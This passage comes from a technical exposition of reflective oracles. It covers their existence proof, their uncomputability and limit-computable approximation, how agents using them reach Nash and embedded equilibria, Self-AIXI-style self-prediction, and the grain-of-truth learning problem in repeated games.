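A can also print 1 with probability q by comparing a random number with q, as in the first section. The chance that the comparison is unfinished after n queries is 2⁻ⁿ, so A makes two queries on average.

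With a reflective oracle, the copying and reversing programs of the previous section halt almost surely. Instead of running each other, they query the oracle, so that A prints 1 with the probability that B prints 1, and B prints 0 with the probability that A prints 1. These conditions are consistent only if each program prints 1 with probability 1/2. If both programs copy, they print 1 with the same probability, which the oracle determines.

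With a reflective oracle, a predictor P can also meet all three assumptions of the previous section's impossibility proof: halting, accuracy and access. P makes three queries and returns the midpoint of the remaining interval, which is within 1/16 of q. The program D from that proof, which does the opposite of what P predicts, now prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2. P returns 9/16 on half of D's runs and 7/16 on the other half. Both estimates are within 1/16 of 1/2, so P is accurate even though D reverses its predictions.

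The version of the proof for predictors that flip coins also fails, because D can no longer compute by brute force how often P returns a high estimate. That frequency depends on the oracle's answers, so D can find it only by making more queries, whose answers may also be random.

### Why reflective oracles exist

The definition is circular, since a program's probabilities depend on the oracle's answers, which depend on those probabilities. For a program with a single query, a solution can be found on a graph with q on the horizontal axis and r, the probability of the answer 1, on the vertical axis. If the query's threshold is 1/2, the oracle's rules give r = 0 to the left of 1/2 and r = 1 to the right. At 1/2 they allow every r from 0 to 1, so a vertical segment joins the two horizontal parts of the graph. Reverser's code gives the line q = 1 − r, which crosses the graph once, in the middle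 of the segment. Follower's code gives the line q = r, which crosses it at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the oracle had to give a fixed answer at the threshold, only the two ends of the segment would remain, and Reverser's line would pass between them, leaving no solution.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general case by treating all programs together. They count a program's memory as part of the program, so that a program that has taken one step is simply another program. A candidate solution assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every program, as its value of q, and another to every query, as the probability of the answer 1. From any candidate, the following rules produce new numbers:

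- A program that has just printed 1 gets 1, and one that has just printed 0 gets 0.
- A program whose next step is an ordinary calculation gets the old number of the program it turns into.
- A program about to flip a coin gets the average of the old numbers of the two programs it may turn into. For a program about to query the oracle, the average is weighted by the old probability of each answer.
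- A query gets 1 if the program's old number is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, every number from 0 to 1 is allowed.

A candidate is consistent if it is a fixed point, meaning that the rules, applied to it, allow the same candidate as a result. Shizuo Kakutani proved that certain rules always have a fixed point even though they allow several results, and Ky Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The theorem requires the set of allowed results to be non-empty, closed and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two allowed results is also allowed. The last rule meets this requirement because it allows every probability from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which includes all mixtures of the two fixed answers.

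The theorem also requires that if a sequence of candidates converges, and the new answers the rules allow for them converge too, then the rules allow the limiting answers for the limiting candidate. Suppose a program's number is above p in the limiting candidate. From some point on, it is above p in the sequence too, so the new answers are all 1, and so is their limit. The same argument works below p, and at p the rules allow any limit.

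We still need to check that a fixed point gives a reflective oracle. If we follow the rules for t steps, we find that a program's number is at least its chance of printing 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus its chance of printing 0 within t steps. As t grows, these bounds approach the two bounds on q in the definition. If a program loops forever, the rules only require its number to equal itself, or to equal the numbers of the other programs in the loop, so any value works.

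A fixed point gives the same number to a program and to any second program that only runs the first and copies its output, even if the first never halts. The definition of a reflective oracle does not require this, so a reflective oracle could complete the two programs differently. *Multibit reflective oracles* makes this kind of agreement part of the definition.

### Why no reflective oracle is computable

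The fixed-point theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't give a method for finding one, and no program can compute one. Suppose that, for some reflective oracle, a program could compute the probability of answering 1 to each query, to within any requested error. We could then compute each probability to within 1/3, and answer 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. These answers would satisfy the oracle's rules, because either answer is allowed at the threshold.

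Binary search with these answers would give an ordinary program that always halts and accurately predicts every ordinary program that halts almost surely. We proved in the previous section that no such program exists, because D could run it on D's own code and print the opposite.

The argument also rules out a program that imitates the oracle by flipping coins. If the imitation halted almost surely and gave each answer with the right probability, we could compute those probabilities by brute force.

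### Approximating a reflective oracle in the limit

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can output guesses that converge to the oracle's probability of giving each answer. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to their stricter definition and to programs with more than two outputs.

The construction lists all queries in a fixed order and fills in longer and longer tables. A table at level k covers the first k queries and gives each a probability of the answer 1, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a table, we run the programs named in those queries for k steps on every sequence of coin flips, taking the oracle's answers from the table. To allow for rounding, we lower the probability of each answer by 2⁻ᵏ, or to 0 if it is smaller than 2⁻ᵏ. We count the leftover probability as a run without output,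 and do the same for any run that takes more than k steps or makes a query that is not in the table.

The test therefore gives lower bounds on each program's probabilities of printing 1 and 0. A table fails if its answer is not 1 when the lower bound for printing 1 is above p, or not 0 when the lower bound for printing 0 is above 1 − p. Further conditions ensure that the answers about each program switch from 1 to 0 only once as p increases. All these checks take finite time.

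A table at level k + 1 may change each earlier entry by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, so after level k an entry can change by at most 2⁻ᵏ in total. The search extends the current table with any permitted table that passes the test. If none does, it goes back a level and tries another table.

For example, suppose Reverser's question about itself is first on the list and Reverser takes four steps. Considering this query alone, any entry passes at levels 1 to 3, because Reverser has not finished. At level 4, the lower bounds are 1 − r − 1/16 for printing 1 and r − 1/16 for printing 0, so only 7/16, 8/16 and 9/16 pass. If the search chose 0 at the first three levels, it can reach at most 1/16 at level 4, so it has to go back. It can keep the 0 at level 1 and continue with 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16 at levels 2 to 4. At level 10, only entries within 1/1,024 of 1/2 pass, and the entries converge to 1/2.

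The search never runs out of tables, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every level. This step still relies on the fixed-point theorem. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and the first k tables eventually stop changing. As k grows, the lower bounds rise to the programs' true probabilities, and the limit satisfies the rules. Wyeth and colleagues use a margin of 2⁻ᵏ, which guarantees that the lower bounds never fall from one level to the next. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a margin half as large, which does not guarantee this.

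We can never be sure that the current tables are final, because a table can have permitted extensions for a thousand levels and then have none. The search is also impractical, since for programs with two outputs there are about 10³⁰ possible tables at level 10 alone.

### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs print, but this does not necessarily let it solve the halting problem. Let B run an ordinary program Q and print 1 if Q finishes. If Q halts, B's q is 1. If Q never halts, B prints nothing, and q may be any number from 0 to 1, including 1. So a query about B need not show whether Q halts.

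*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that no single program can decide which programs halt with every reflective oracle. The proof applies to each limit-computable reflective oracle on its own. A program that can decide halting can compute any limit-computable number to within a known error, because it can check whether the guesses ever change by more than a given amount after a given stage. So a program that could decide halting with such an oracle could also compute the oracle's probability of answering 1 to a query about that program. It could then print the opposite, as D did, which leads to the same contradiction.

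Some other reflective oracles contain the answers to the halting problem. Suppose B loops forever on every input n. The definition allows q to be 3/4 if ordinary program n halts and 1/4 if it does not. B makes no queries, so by the result about closed sets of programs, some complete reflective oracle assigns these values. Querying this oracle about B on input n with p = 1/2 reveals whether program n halts. By the argument above, this oracle cannot be limit-computable.

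Wyeth and colleagues use the same freedom to show that every probability measure on sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Every measure that is computable without an oracle can be sampled with every reflective oracle, but they leave open whether any other measure can.

Even an oracle that decides halting for ordinary programs cannot decide it for programs that use the oracle. *Multibit reflective oracles* gives the usual reason, which is that a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself loop forever, then loop exactly when the answer is no.

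### Finitely many queries

Reflective answers are computable for a finite set of queries about programs that always halt, as Taylor pointed out in a comment on an early version of the idea. The set must be closed, meaning that the programs in its queries make only queries that belong to the set. There must also be a limit on the number of calls each program makes.

As an example, let T ask twice whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2. It prints 0 if both answers are 1, and prints 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, then T prints 1 with probability 1 − r², because the two calls are independent. If r were 0, T would always print 1, and the answer should have been 1. If r were 1, T would always print 0, and the answer should have been 0. The probability must therefore equal the threshold, so

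1 − r² = 1/2,

and r = 1/√2, or about 0.707. T prints 1 exactly half the time, but the oracle must answer 1 about 71% of the time.

The same method works for any such set. If there are n queries, each program's probability of printing 1 is a polynomial in the n unknown answer probabilities. Each query has three possible cases: the answer is always 0 and the polynomial is at most p, the answer is always 1 and the polynomial is at least p, or the polynomial equals p and the answer may be random. This gives 3ⁿ systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. Known algorithms can decide whether each system has a solution and, if it does, calculate one to any accuracy. The existence theorem guarantees that at least one system has a solution.

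Fallenstein and colleagues instead convert the queries into a game. If no program makes more than B calls, the game has n(2B + 1) players, each with two options. For each query, one player chooses option 1 with the probability that the oracle should answer 1. Another B players imitate that player so that repeated calls get independent answers, and B more have payoffs that force the imitations to be exact. For T, the game has five players. At any Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the players' probabilities give valid answers, so any algorithm that finds equilibria also finds reflective answers.

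This does not contradict the proof that no reflective oracle is computable. Suppose D runs the equation-solving method on the query about D itself and then prints the opposite of the result. To set up the equation, the method must run D to get its output, but D runs the method again, so neither ever finishes. The method applies only to programs that always halt, so it does not apply to D, and no program can check in general whether this condition holds.

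When the condition holds, we can add queries without changing the earlier answers, because the programs in the original closed set never make the new queries. By the existence theorem, the new queries have answers consistent with the earlier ones.

### Computable maps without computable fixed points

The finite method does not cover programs that use binary search, because they may make any number of queries at any number of thresholds. Classical results about fixed points are relevant to this case. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous map of a square into itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point that the map leaves where it is. But Orevkov in 1963 and Baigger in 1985 constructed computable maps of the square that have no computable fixed point. A program can calculate, to any accuracy, where Baigger's map sends any given point, yet every fixed point of the map has at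 least one uncomputable coordinate.

These results show only that a fixed-point theorem does not guarantee a computable solution, so they do not by themselves prove that reflective oracles are uncomputable. Many particular maps have computable solutions, and in the finite case one always exists because the solutions come from polynomial equations with rational coefficients. The uncomputability of reflective oracles follows from the program D that reverses the computed answer.

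But we can turn Baigger's map into a pair of programs. Let f be the map, with coordinates f₁ and f₂. A uses binary search to approximate its own q and B's, which we can call a and b, and prints 1 with probability f₁(a, b). B does the same and prints 1 with probability f₂(a, b). To print 1 with the right probability, each program compares a random number with better and better approximations, so both halt almost surely. Their values of q are then their true output probabilities, and therefore

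a = f₁(a, b) and b = f₂(a, b).

The pair (a, b) is a fixed point of f, so at least one of the two probabilities is uncomputable, whichever reflective oracle the programs use. Halting almost surely therefore doesn't guarantee computable output probabilities for programs with a reflective oracle, even when only two programs are involved, although it does for ordinary programs, as the first section showed.

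If a single program depends only on its own q, however, some reflective oracle gives it a computable probability. This is because every computable map of the interval from 0 to 1 into itself has a computable fixed point, although no general method finds one from the map's program. Other reflective oracles may give the program an uncomputable probability. For example, if it prints 1 with probability equal to its own q, every number from 0 to 1 is consistent, including the uncomputable ones.

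For Baigger's map, the oracle constructed by Wyeth and colleagues makes both a and b at worst limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can list guesses that converge to them.

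## Expected values of actions when other agents use the same oracle

An agent with a reflective oracle can find the output probabilities of programs that use the same oracle, even when those programs react to the agent. To choose an action, it also needs expected values, which are averages over everything the other agents and the rest of the world may do. We first assume that each agent knows the others' source code.

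### Computing the value of an action

Wyeth and colleagues study games that go on forever. At each step, every player chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A player's strategy is a program that reads the player's own past actions and percepts and samples the next action. For player 1, the rules of the game and the other players' strategies form a single environment, which receives player 1's actions and returns percepts.

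With the oracle, player 1 can compute the probability of each next percept. It finds the probabilities of the other players' actions by binary search and combines them with the probabilities in the rules. If player 1 can't see the other players' moves, it averages over the moves they may have made, giving more weight to those that make its past percepts likely. To do this, it divides by the probability of its past percepts, which is positive for any history that can occur.

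Players usually value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose player 1 gives the reward at step k the weight 0.05 × 0.95ᵏ⁻¹. These weights add up to 1, and the value of an action is the expected weighted sum of the rewards that follow it. The weights after step n add up to 0.95ⁿ. Since no reward exceeds 1, ignoring everything after 90 steps changes the value by less than 0.01. There are finitely many histories of 90 steps, so player 1 can approximate the value with a finite sum of products of numbers that it can compute with the oracle. The calculation is far from practical, since with two actions and two percepts per step there are more than 10⁵⁴ histories.

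The cutoff depends on the bound on rewards. Kaminski and Katoen's program from the first section has no such bound, so no cutoff gives a known error. Player 1 must also be able to compute the weight remaining after each step. Wyeth and colleagues assume this separately, because it doesn't follow from each weight being computable. For example, let the weight of step k be the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over all ordinary programs i that halt after exactly k steps. Each weight is computable, but their total is the uncomputable number h.

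The value of an action also depends on what player 1 does later. If player 1 will act as well as possible, the value at each later step is the largest of the values of the actions available then. A program can approximate this maximum without finding out which action has the largest value.

### Choosing between equally good actions

To choose between actions a and b, however, player 1 must find out whether V(a) or V(b) is larger. Approximations cannot answer this threshold question when the two values are exactly equal. Player 1 could compute both values to within ε/2 and take the action with the higher result, which guarantees a value within ε of the best. Choosing an exactly optimal action takes one more query.

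Fallenstein and colleagues construct a program E that prints 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2.

The probability that E prints 1 lies between 0 and 1 because the expected values of a and b do, and it is above 1/2 exactly when a is better than b. The agent queries the oracle about whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes a if the answer is 1 and b if it is 0. If a and b are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

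For a single decision, E runs the world once with action a and once with action b, which gives utilities u(a) and u(b) between 0 and 1, and prints 1 with probability (u(a) − u(b) + 1)/2. Averaged over all runs, this is the required probability, so E doesn't have to calculate any expected values. In one of Fallenstein and colleagues' examples, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If we count $20 as 1 and $15 as 0.75, the program that compares action 1 with action 0 prints 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

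With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. In games with many steps, Wyeth and colleagues use the same query, but their E first uses the oracle to compute the two values as accurately as it needs to print 1 with the right probability.

### From best responses to an equilibrium

The procedure above takes the rules of a game and the other players' programs and produces a best response to those programs. If all players use this procedure, each best response depends on the others. By the recursion theorem, we can still write the programs so that each contains the source code of all of them.

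In a single-round game, player 1's program constructs E₁, the program that compares player 1's two actions, and queries the oracle about it once. E₁ runs player 2's program, which constructs E₂ and queries the oracle about it once. Player 2's program never runs E₂, so every program halts. The oracle's answers about E₁ and E₂ still depend on each other, but consistent answers exist because a reflective oracle exists.

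Each player then responds optimally to what the others actually do, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. For games with one round and two actions per player, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers about E₁, E₂ and so on follow the rules for a reflective oracle. Every reflective oracle therefore produces an equilibrium, and every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

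Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games that never end. The players also respond optimally after histories that have probability 0, which game theorists call subgame perfection. If the reflective oracle is limit-computable, the equilibrium strategies are too.

### An example with unequal payoffs

Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 2 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails. Player 2 wins 1 if the coins differ. In each cell of the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

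| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

To bring player 1's payoffs into the range from 0 to 1, we halve them. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Heads is then worth s₂ to player 1, and tails is worth (1 − s₂)/2. To player 2, heads is worth 1 − s₁ and tails is worth s₁. The comparison programs, which print 1 in favour of heads, therefore have these probabilities of printing 1:

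E₁: (s₂ − (1 − s₂)/2 + 1)/2 = (1 + 3s₂)/4

E₂: ((1 − s₁) − s₁ + 1)/2 = 1 − s₁

Each player shows heads when the oracle answers 1, so s₁ and s₂ are also the oracle's probabilities of answering 1 to the two queries. E₁'s probability is above 1/2 exactly when s₂ is above 1/3. If s₂ is above 1/3, the oracle always answers 1 to player 1, so s₁ = 1. E₂'s probability is then 0, so the oracle always answers 0 to player 2 and s₂ = 0, which is a contradiction. If s₂ is below 1/3, player 1 always shows tails, so player 2 always shows heads and s₂ = 1, which is also a contradiction. So s₂ = 1/3.

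E₁'s probability is now exactly 1/2, and the rules for player 1's query allow any s₁. But if s₁ were above 1/2, player 2 would always show tails, and if it were below 1/2, player 2 would always show heads. Since s₂ is 1/3, s₁ must be 1/2.

Every reflective oracle therefore makes player 1 show heads half the time and player 2 show heads a third of the time. E₁ and E₂ both print 1 with probability exactly 1/2, yet the oracle has to randomize its answers to the two queries with different probabilities. Player 1's higher payoff for matching heads affects only player 2's probability. If that payoff were 3 instead of 2, player 2 would show heads a quarter of the time, and player 1 would still show heads half the time.

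Neither player's program flips a coin, so all the randomness in their choices comes from the oracle. Player 1 can use binary search to find that s₂ is close to 1/3, and therefore that each of its own actions is worth close to 2/3 in the original payoffs. It would lose nothing by always showing heads against this opponent. The rule for player 2's query, not any preference of player 1, keeps s₁ at 1/2.

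### Conditioning on one's own action

The agents so far evaluate an action by putting it in place of their own output and leaving everything else unchanged. Philosophers call this causal decision theory. It is well known to recommend defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Suppose that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. Whatever the copy does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. After we divide the payoffs by 3, the program that compares defecting with cooperating prints 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The oracle therefore always answers 1, and both copies defect.

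Evidential decision theory instead uses the expected reward conditional on the action. An agent that is certain it faces a copy expects a reward of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. To calculate such an expectation, the agent needs probabilities for its own actions as well as for its percepts.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, assigns no probabilities to its own actions. It predicts percepts with a mixture of the predictions of all programs, treats its actions as inputs from outside, and assumes that it will choose every later action optimally. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, using a second mixture over the strategies it may be following. For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as the second mixture predicts,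 and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. This replaces a search through all possible plans with a single comparison, much as some game-playing programs learn to imitate the results of their own search. As Self-AIXI acts, the second mixture learns from the improved choices and predicts more of them.

For this to work, Self-AIXI's mixture must include its own strategy, but Catt and colleagues did not construct such a mixture. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle. The strategies computable with the oracle have a mixture that is also computable with it. Self-AIXI can then compute the value of each action and break ties by querying the oracle, so its own strategy is also computable with the oracle and is therefore in the mixture. Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula in the original paper that did not update the agent's prediction of itself on the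 action being considered.

### One predictor for actions and percepts

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, goes further and uses a single predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. After a history, the agent takes the action a that maximises

E[weighted sum of future rewards | history, a].

This is an expectation conditional on the agent's own action. The predictor is a program that draws the next symbol given the earlier ones, so the oracle gives the predictor's conditional probabilities without a division, and the agent can use them to compute the expectation. The predictor gives every finite history a positive probability, so the condition never has probability 0. Wyeth leaves open what happens when the agent learns so much about itself that the probabilities of some actions become extremely small.

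With the oracle, using one predictor instead of two makes little difference. Wyeth argues that the single predictor gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that Self-AIXI's two mixtures give it, and vice versa. An agent of either kind can therefore learn what the other kind assumes about how an agent's actions and environment are connected.

An agent that predicts its own later actions can allow for its own mistakes. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, because it always plans to behave properly once inside. Wyeth's agent can learn from experience that it acts erratically in those rooms, and so stay out of them.

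The same caution can block a good plan. In the "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0. Suppose also that the agent gives probability 0.8 to strategies that stay, 0.1 to strategies that jump in and swim, and 0.1 to strategies that jump in and sink. Given that it jumps, its probability of swimming is 1/2, so jumping is worth 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so it stays. If it were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0. But it gets no evidence of this while it stays on the island.

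AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will make the best choice later. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, since the same assumption that leads AIXI to cross the water also leads it back into the radioactive rooms. Occasional random actions would help. Wyeth argues that if every action always has at least a fixed chance of being taken, the agent's estimates approach the true values, which already include the effects of such errors.

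The post also contains a theorem about self-trust, which Wyeth has since marked as broken. It assumes a deterministic environment and an agent that gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true hypothesis about its environment and its own strategy. If δ is small enough, according to the theorem, the strategy is within ε of optimal. The proof expands the agent's estimates of future reward as a series of maxima over later actions. This step is invalid because the estimates for actions the agent does not take can be too low. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that it may be repairable with a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

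In Sink or swim, an agent can satisfy the theorem's assumption and still do badly. Suppose the agent stays on the island. It gives weight 0.999 to the true hypothesis, under which it stays, and nearly all the rest to one under which it jumps and sinks. Conditioning on a jump eliminates the first hypothesis, however much weight it had. The agent therefore expects to drown if it jumps, so it stays. It gets 0.6 when it could have had 1, even though it predicted its own action correctly, and making δ smaller does not help.

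### The same idea without an oracle

The oracle matters here because it lets the predictor include the agent's own strategy among its hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine what can go wrong without it. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's ordinary predictor to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. That predictor covers only lower semicomputable hypotheses, so it leaves out the agent's own strategy, which is harder to compute. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

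In the example, each action is a bit, and the next percept is the same bit. Even in this simple environment, for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably assigns high probability to the next percept matching the action. Infinitely often, it gives the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts, given the actions, shrinks to 0. AIXI's usual mixture avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given and includes "copy the last action" among its hypotheses. The probability it gives to the correct percepts therefore never falls below the positive weight of that hypothesis.

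Solomonoff's predictor is only a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter show that dividing these probabilities by their sum is enough for the predictor to learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. They do not know whether this extends to environments with randomness. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the harmful sequences, so the predictor's possible failure does not prove that the agent fails.

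### Agents that resemble one another

If an agent can have copies, its own actions are evidence about what the copies will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of agents that use this evidence. Each of the agent's hypotheses, which the paper calls universes, describes the agent and its environment together. In a repeated game, under every hypothesis, a player's move has no influence on the other players' moves in the same round. But the agent is uncertain which hypothesis is true, and its own move changes the probabilities it assigns to them.

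The paper illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical. They use the payoffs above and care only about the current round. Each gives prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic strategies. Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from that prior would have made all the moves so far. Because both agents always move alike, the first hypothesis gives the history probability m and the second gives it m². The probability c that the other is a copy is therefore

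c = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting if the other agent is a copy, and 1 less if it is not. The agent therefore cooperates when c, the probability that the other is a copy, is above 1/2.

For example, let α be 10%. Suppose that, against an opponent who keeps defecting, 5% of the strategies in the prior defect forever and each of the others has a 1/2 chance of starting to cooperate in each round. After k rounds of mutual defection, m is 0.05 + 0.95 × 2⁻ᵏ.

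| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.525 | 17.5% |
| 2 | 0.288 | 27.9% |
| 3 | 0.169 | 39.7% |
| 4 | 0.109 | 50.4% |

The agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth round on. Every further matching move makes it more likely that they are copies, so they never go back to defecting. If α were below 1/21, or about 4.8%, c would never reach 1/2 and they would defect forever.

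The outcome depends on the prior. The paper argues that α should be large because a Solomonoff prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program for a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as one for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. If the agent's strategy and its environment are instead independent under the prior, the paper proves that the agent behaves exactly like one that learns only from percepts.

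### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, so the paper introduces new equilibrium concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's predictions match what happens, and its strategy is a best response to its beliefs when it treats its own actions as evidence.

If both agents are certain to cooperate, the expected reward given defection is 0/0, so the paper defines it as a limit. If mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε and mutual defection has probability ε, an agent that defects expects the other to defect too, and this remains true as ε goes to 0. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But if an agent instead gives probability ε to the case where it alone defects, defecting is worth 3 and cooperation is no longer a best response. Both beliefs fit the agents' observations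 equally well.

An embedded equilibrium limits this freedom by requiring all agents to evaluate untaken actions with the same distribution over possible universes. That distribution might reflect, for example, that a designer has installed the same program in both players. Mutual cooperation between copies is still an embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but the paper gives an example of a subjective equilibrium that is not embedded.

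The paper proves that in repeated games where everyone sees all moves, the agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, provided each predictor gives positive weight to the true universe and positive probability to every finite history. If all agents have the same predictor, their play approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium. Giving positive weight to the true universe is a demanding condition because that universe contains the agents themselves. Reflective oracles can satisfy it. The paper also proves that an alternative exists, a "reflective universal inductor", which the programs among its own hypotheses can use as a predictor.

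These results weaken when agents also have to learn the rules and the rewards. An agent may then believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never test that belief. The paper shows that, in this setting, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some such beliefs. An agent that does not count its actions as evidence can also cooperate with its copy here, if it believes that the environment copies its moves. This belief is wrong about causation, but it leads to the same conditional expectations and actions as counting its actions as evidence would.

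The agents in these results plan without a time limit. The paper also considers agents that plan k steps ahead and trust their own predictor after that. With k = 1, such an agent chooses like Wyeth's and can fail at sink or swim. Planning two steps ahead is enough to avoid this failure, because the agent then evaluates the jump by the better of its two choices in the water. The paper proves that for a fixed k these agents approach optimal play, as judged by their own beliefs, but only under an extra condition. Roughly, the loss from relying on their predicted behaviour must not be much larger after an unusual action than after the actions they expect to take. It also shows that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy this condition. Agents whose planning horizon grows over time do not need the condition.

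## Learning the probabilities of an unknown program

Agents often have to predict programs whose source code they have never seen. Suppose A observes only the bits that B prints. A can list candidate programs B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and give each a prior weight, with weights that add up to 1. A's probability for a string x is then the weighted average

P(x) = w₁B₁(x) + w₂B₂(x) + w₃B₃(x) + …,

where Bᵢ(x) is the probability that Bᵢ prints x. A's probability that the next bit is 1 is P(x1)/P(x). Candidates that gave high probabilities to the bits so far count for more in this quotient.

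No term of the sum is negative, so P(x) is at least wᵢBᵢ(x) for every string x. P therefore dominates every candidate, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the candidate gives it. This limits A's errors, as measured by log loss. A predictor's log loss on a bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave that bit, so the loss is 1 when p is 1/2 and 0 when p is 1. If the true program has weight 1/1,000, A's total log loss is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, more than that of someone who knows the program, however long the sequence is. With probability 1, A's predictions approach the true probabilities.

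If the true program has weight 0, the argument gives no guarantee. This can easily happen when A and B are learning about each other, because A's candidates for B would then have to include programs that contain a mixture of candidates for A.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies this kind of learning to games that repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, holds private beliefs about the others' strategies, and plays a best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer say that two players' beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. They prove that such players eventually predict future play accurately and come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Roughly, dominance makes the forecasts accurate, so each player is playing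 a best response to a nearly correct forecast.

The players learn only about histories that occur. If two players cooperate forever, neither finds out what the other would have done after a defection.

A weaker condition, absolute continuity, is enough for the theorem. It requires that every event with positive probability under the true strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that this assumption is innocuous in a finitely repeated game but stronger in an infinite one, where it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and A's prior over that probability is uniform between 0 and 1. The event "the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.3" has true probability 1, but A gives it probability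 0. Absolute continuity fails, yet A's forecasts still converge to 0.3, so the condition is not necessary for accurate forecasts.

### A small set that works

The theorem requires a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over the same set. Wyeth and colleagues discuss an example from Kalai and Lehrer, the repeated prisoner's dilemma with "grim trigger" strategies. The strategy gₜ cooperates in rounds 1 to t as long as nobody has defected, and defects otherwise. The strategy g∞ never defects first.

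As in the previous section, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Let each round count 0.9 times as much as the one before. If A is certain that B plays g₉, and so will defect from round 10 on, A's best response is g₈, which defects from round 9 on. Defecting in round 8 would bring A 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 over rounds 8 and 9, while waiting until round 9 brings 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. If A instead gives probability θ to g₉ and the rest to g∞, the best response is g₈ when θ is above 80/99, or about 81%, and g∞ when it is below.

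Whatever prior a player has over the trigger strategies, some trigger strategy is a best response, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. The two players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that adding a single strategy, Tit for Tat, destroys this property. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose A is nearly certain that B plays Tit for Tat, and A has just defected once by accident. B will defect in the next round. A's best response is to cooperate in that round, for a payoff of 0, and keep cooperating. This response is not in the enlarged set, because a trigger strategy would defect in that round and Tit for Tat would defect one round later, copying B's defection.

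### Solomonoff's predictor

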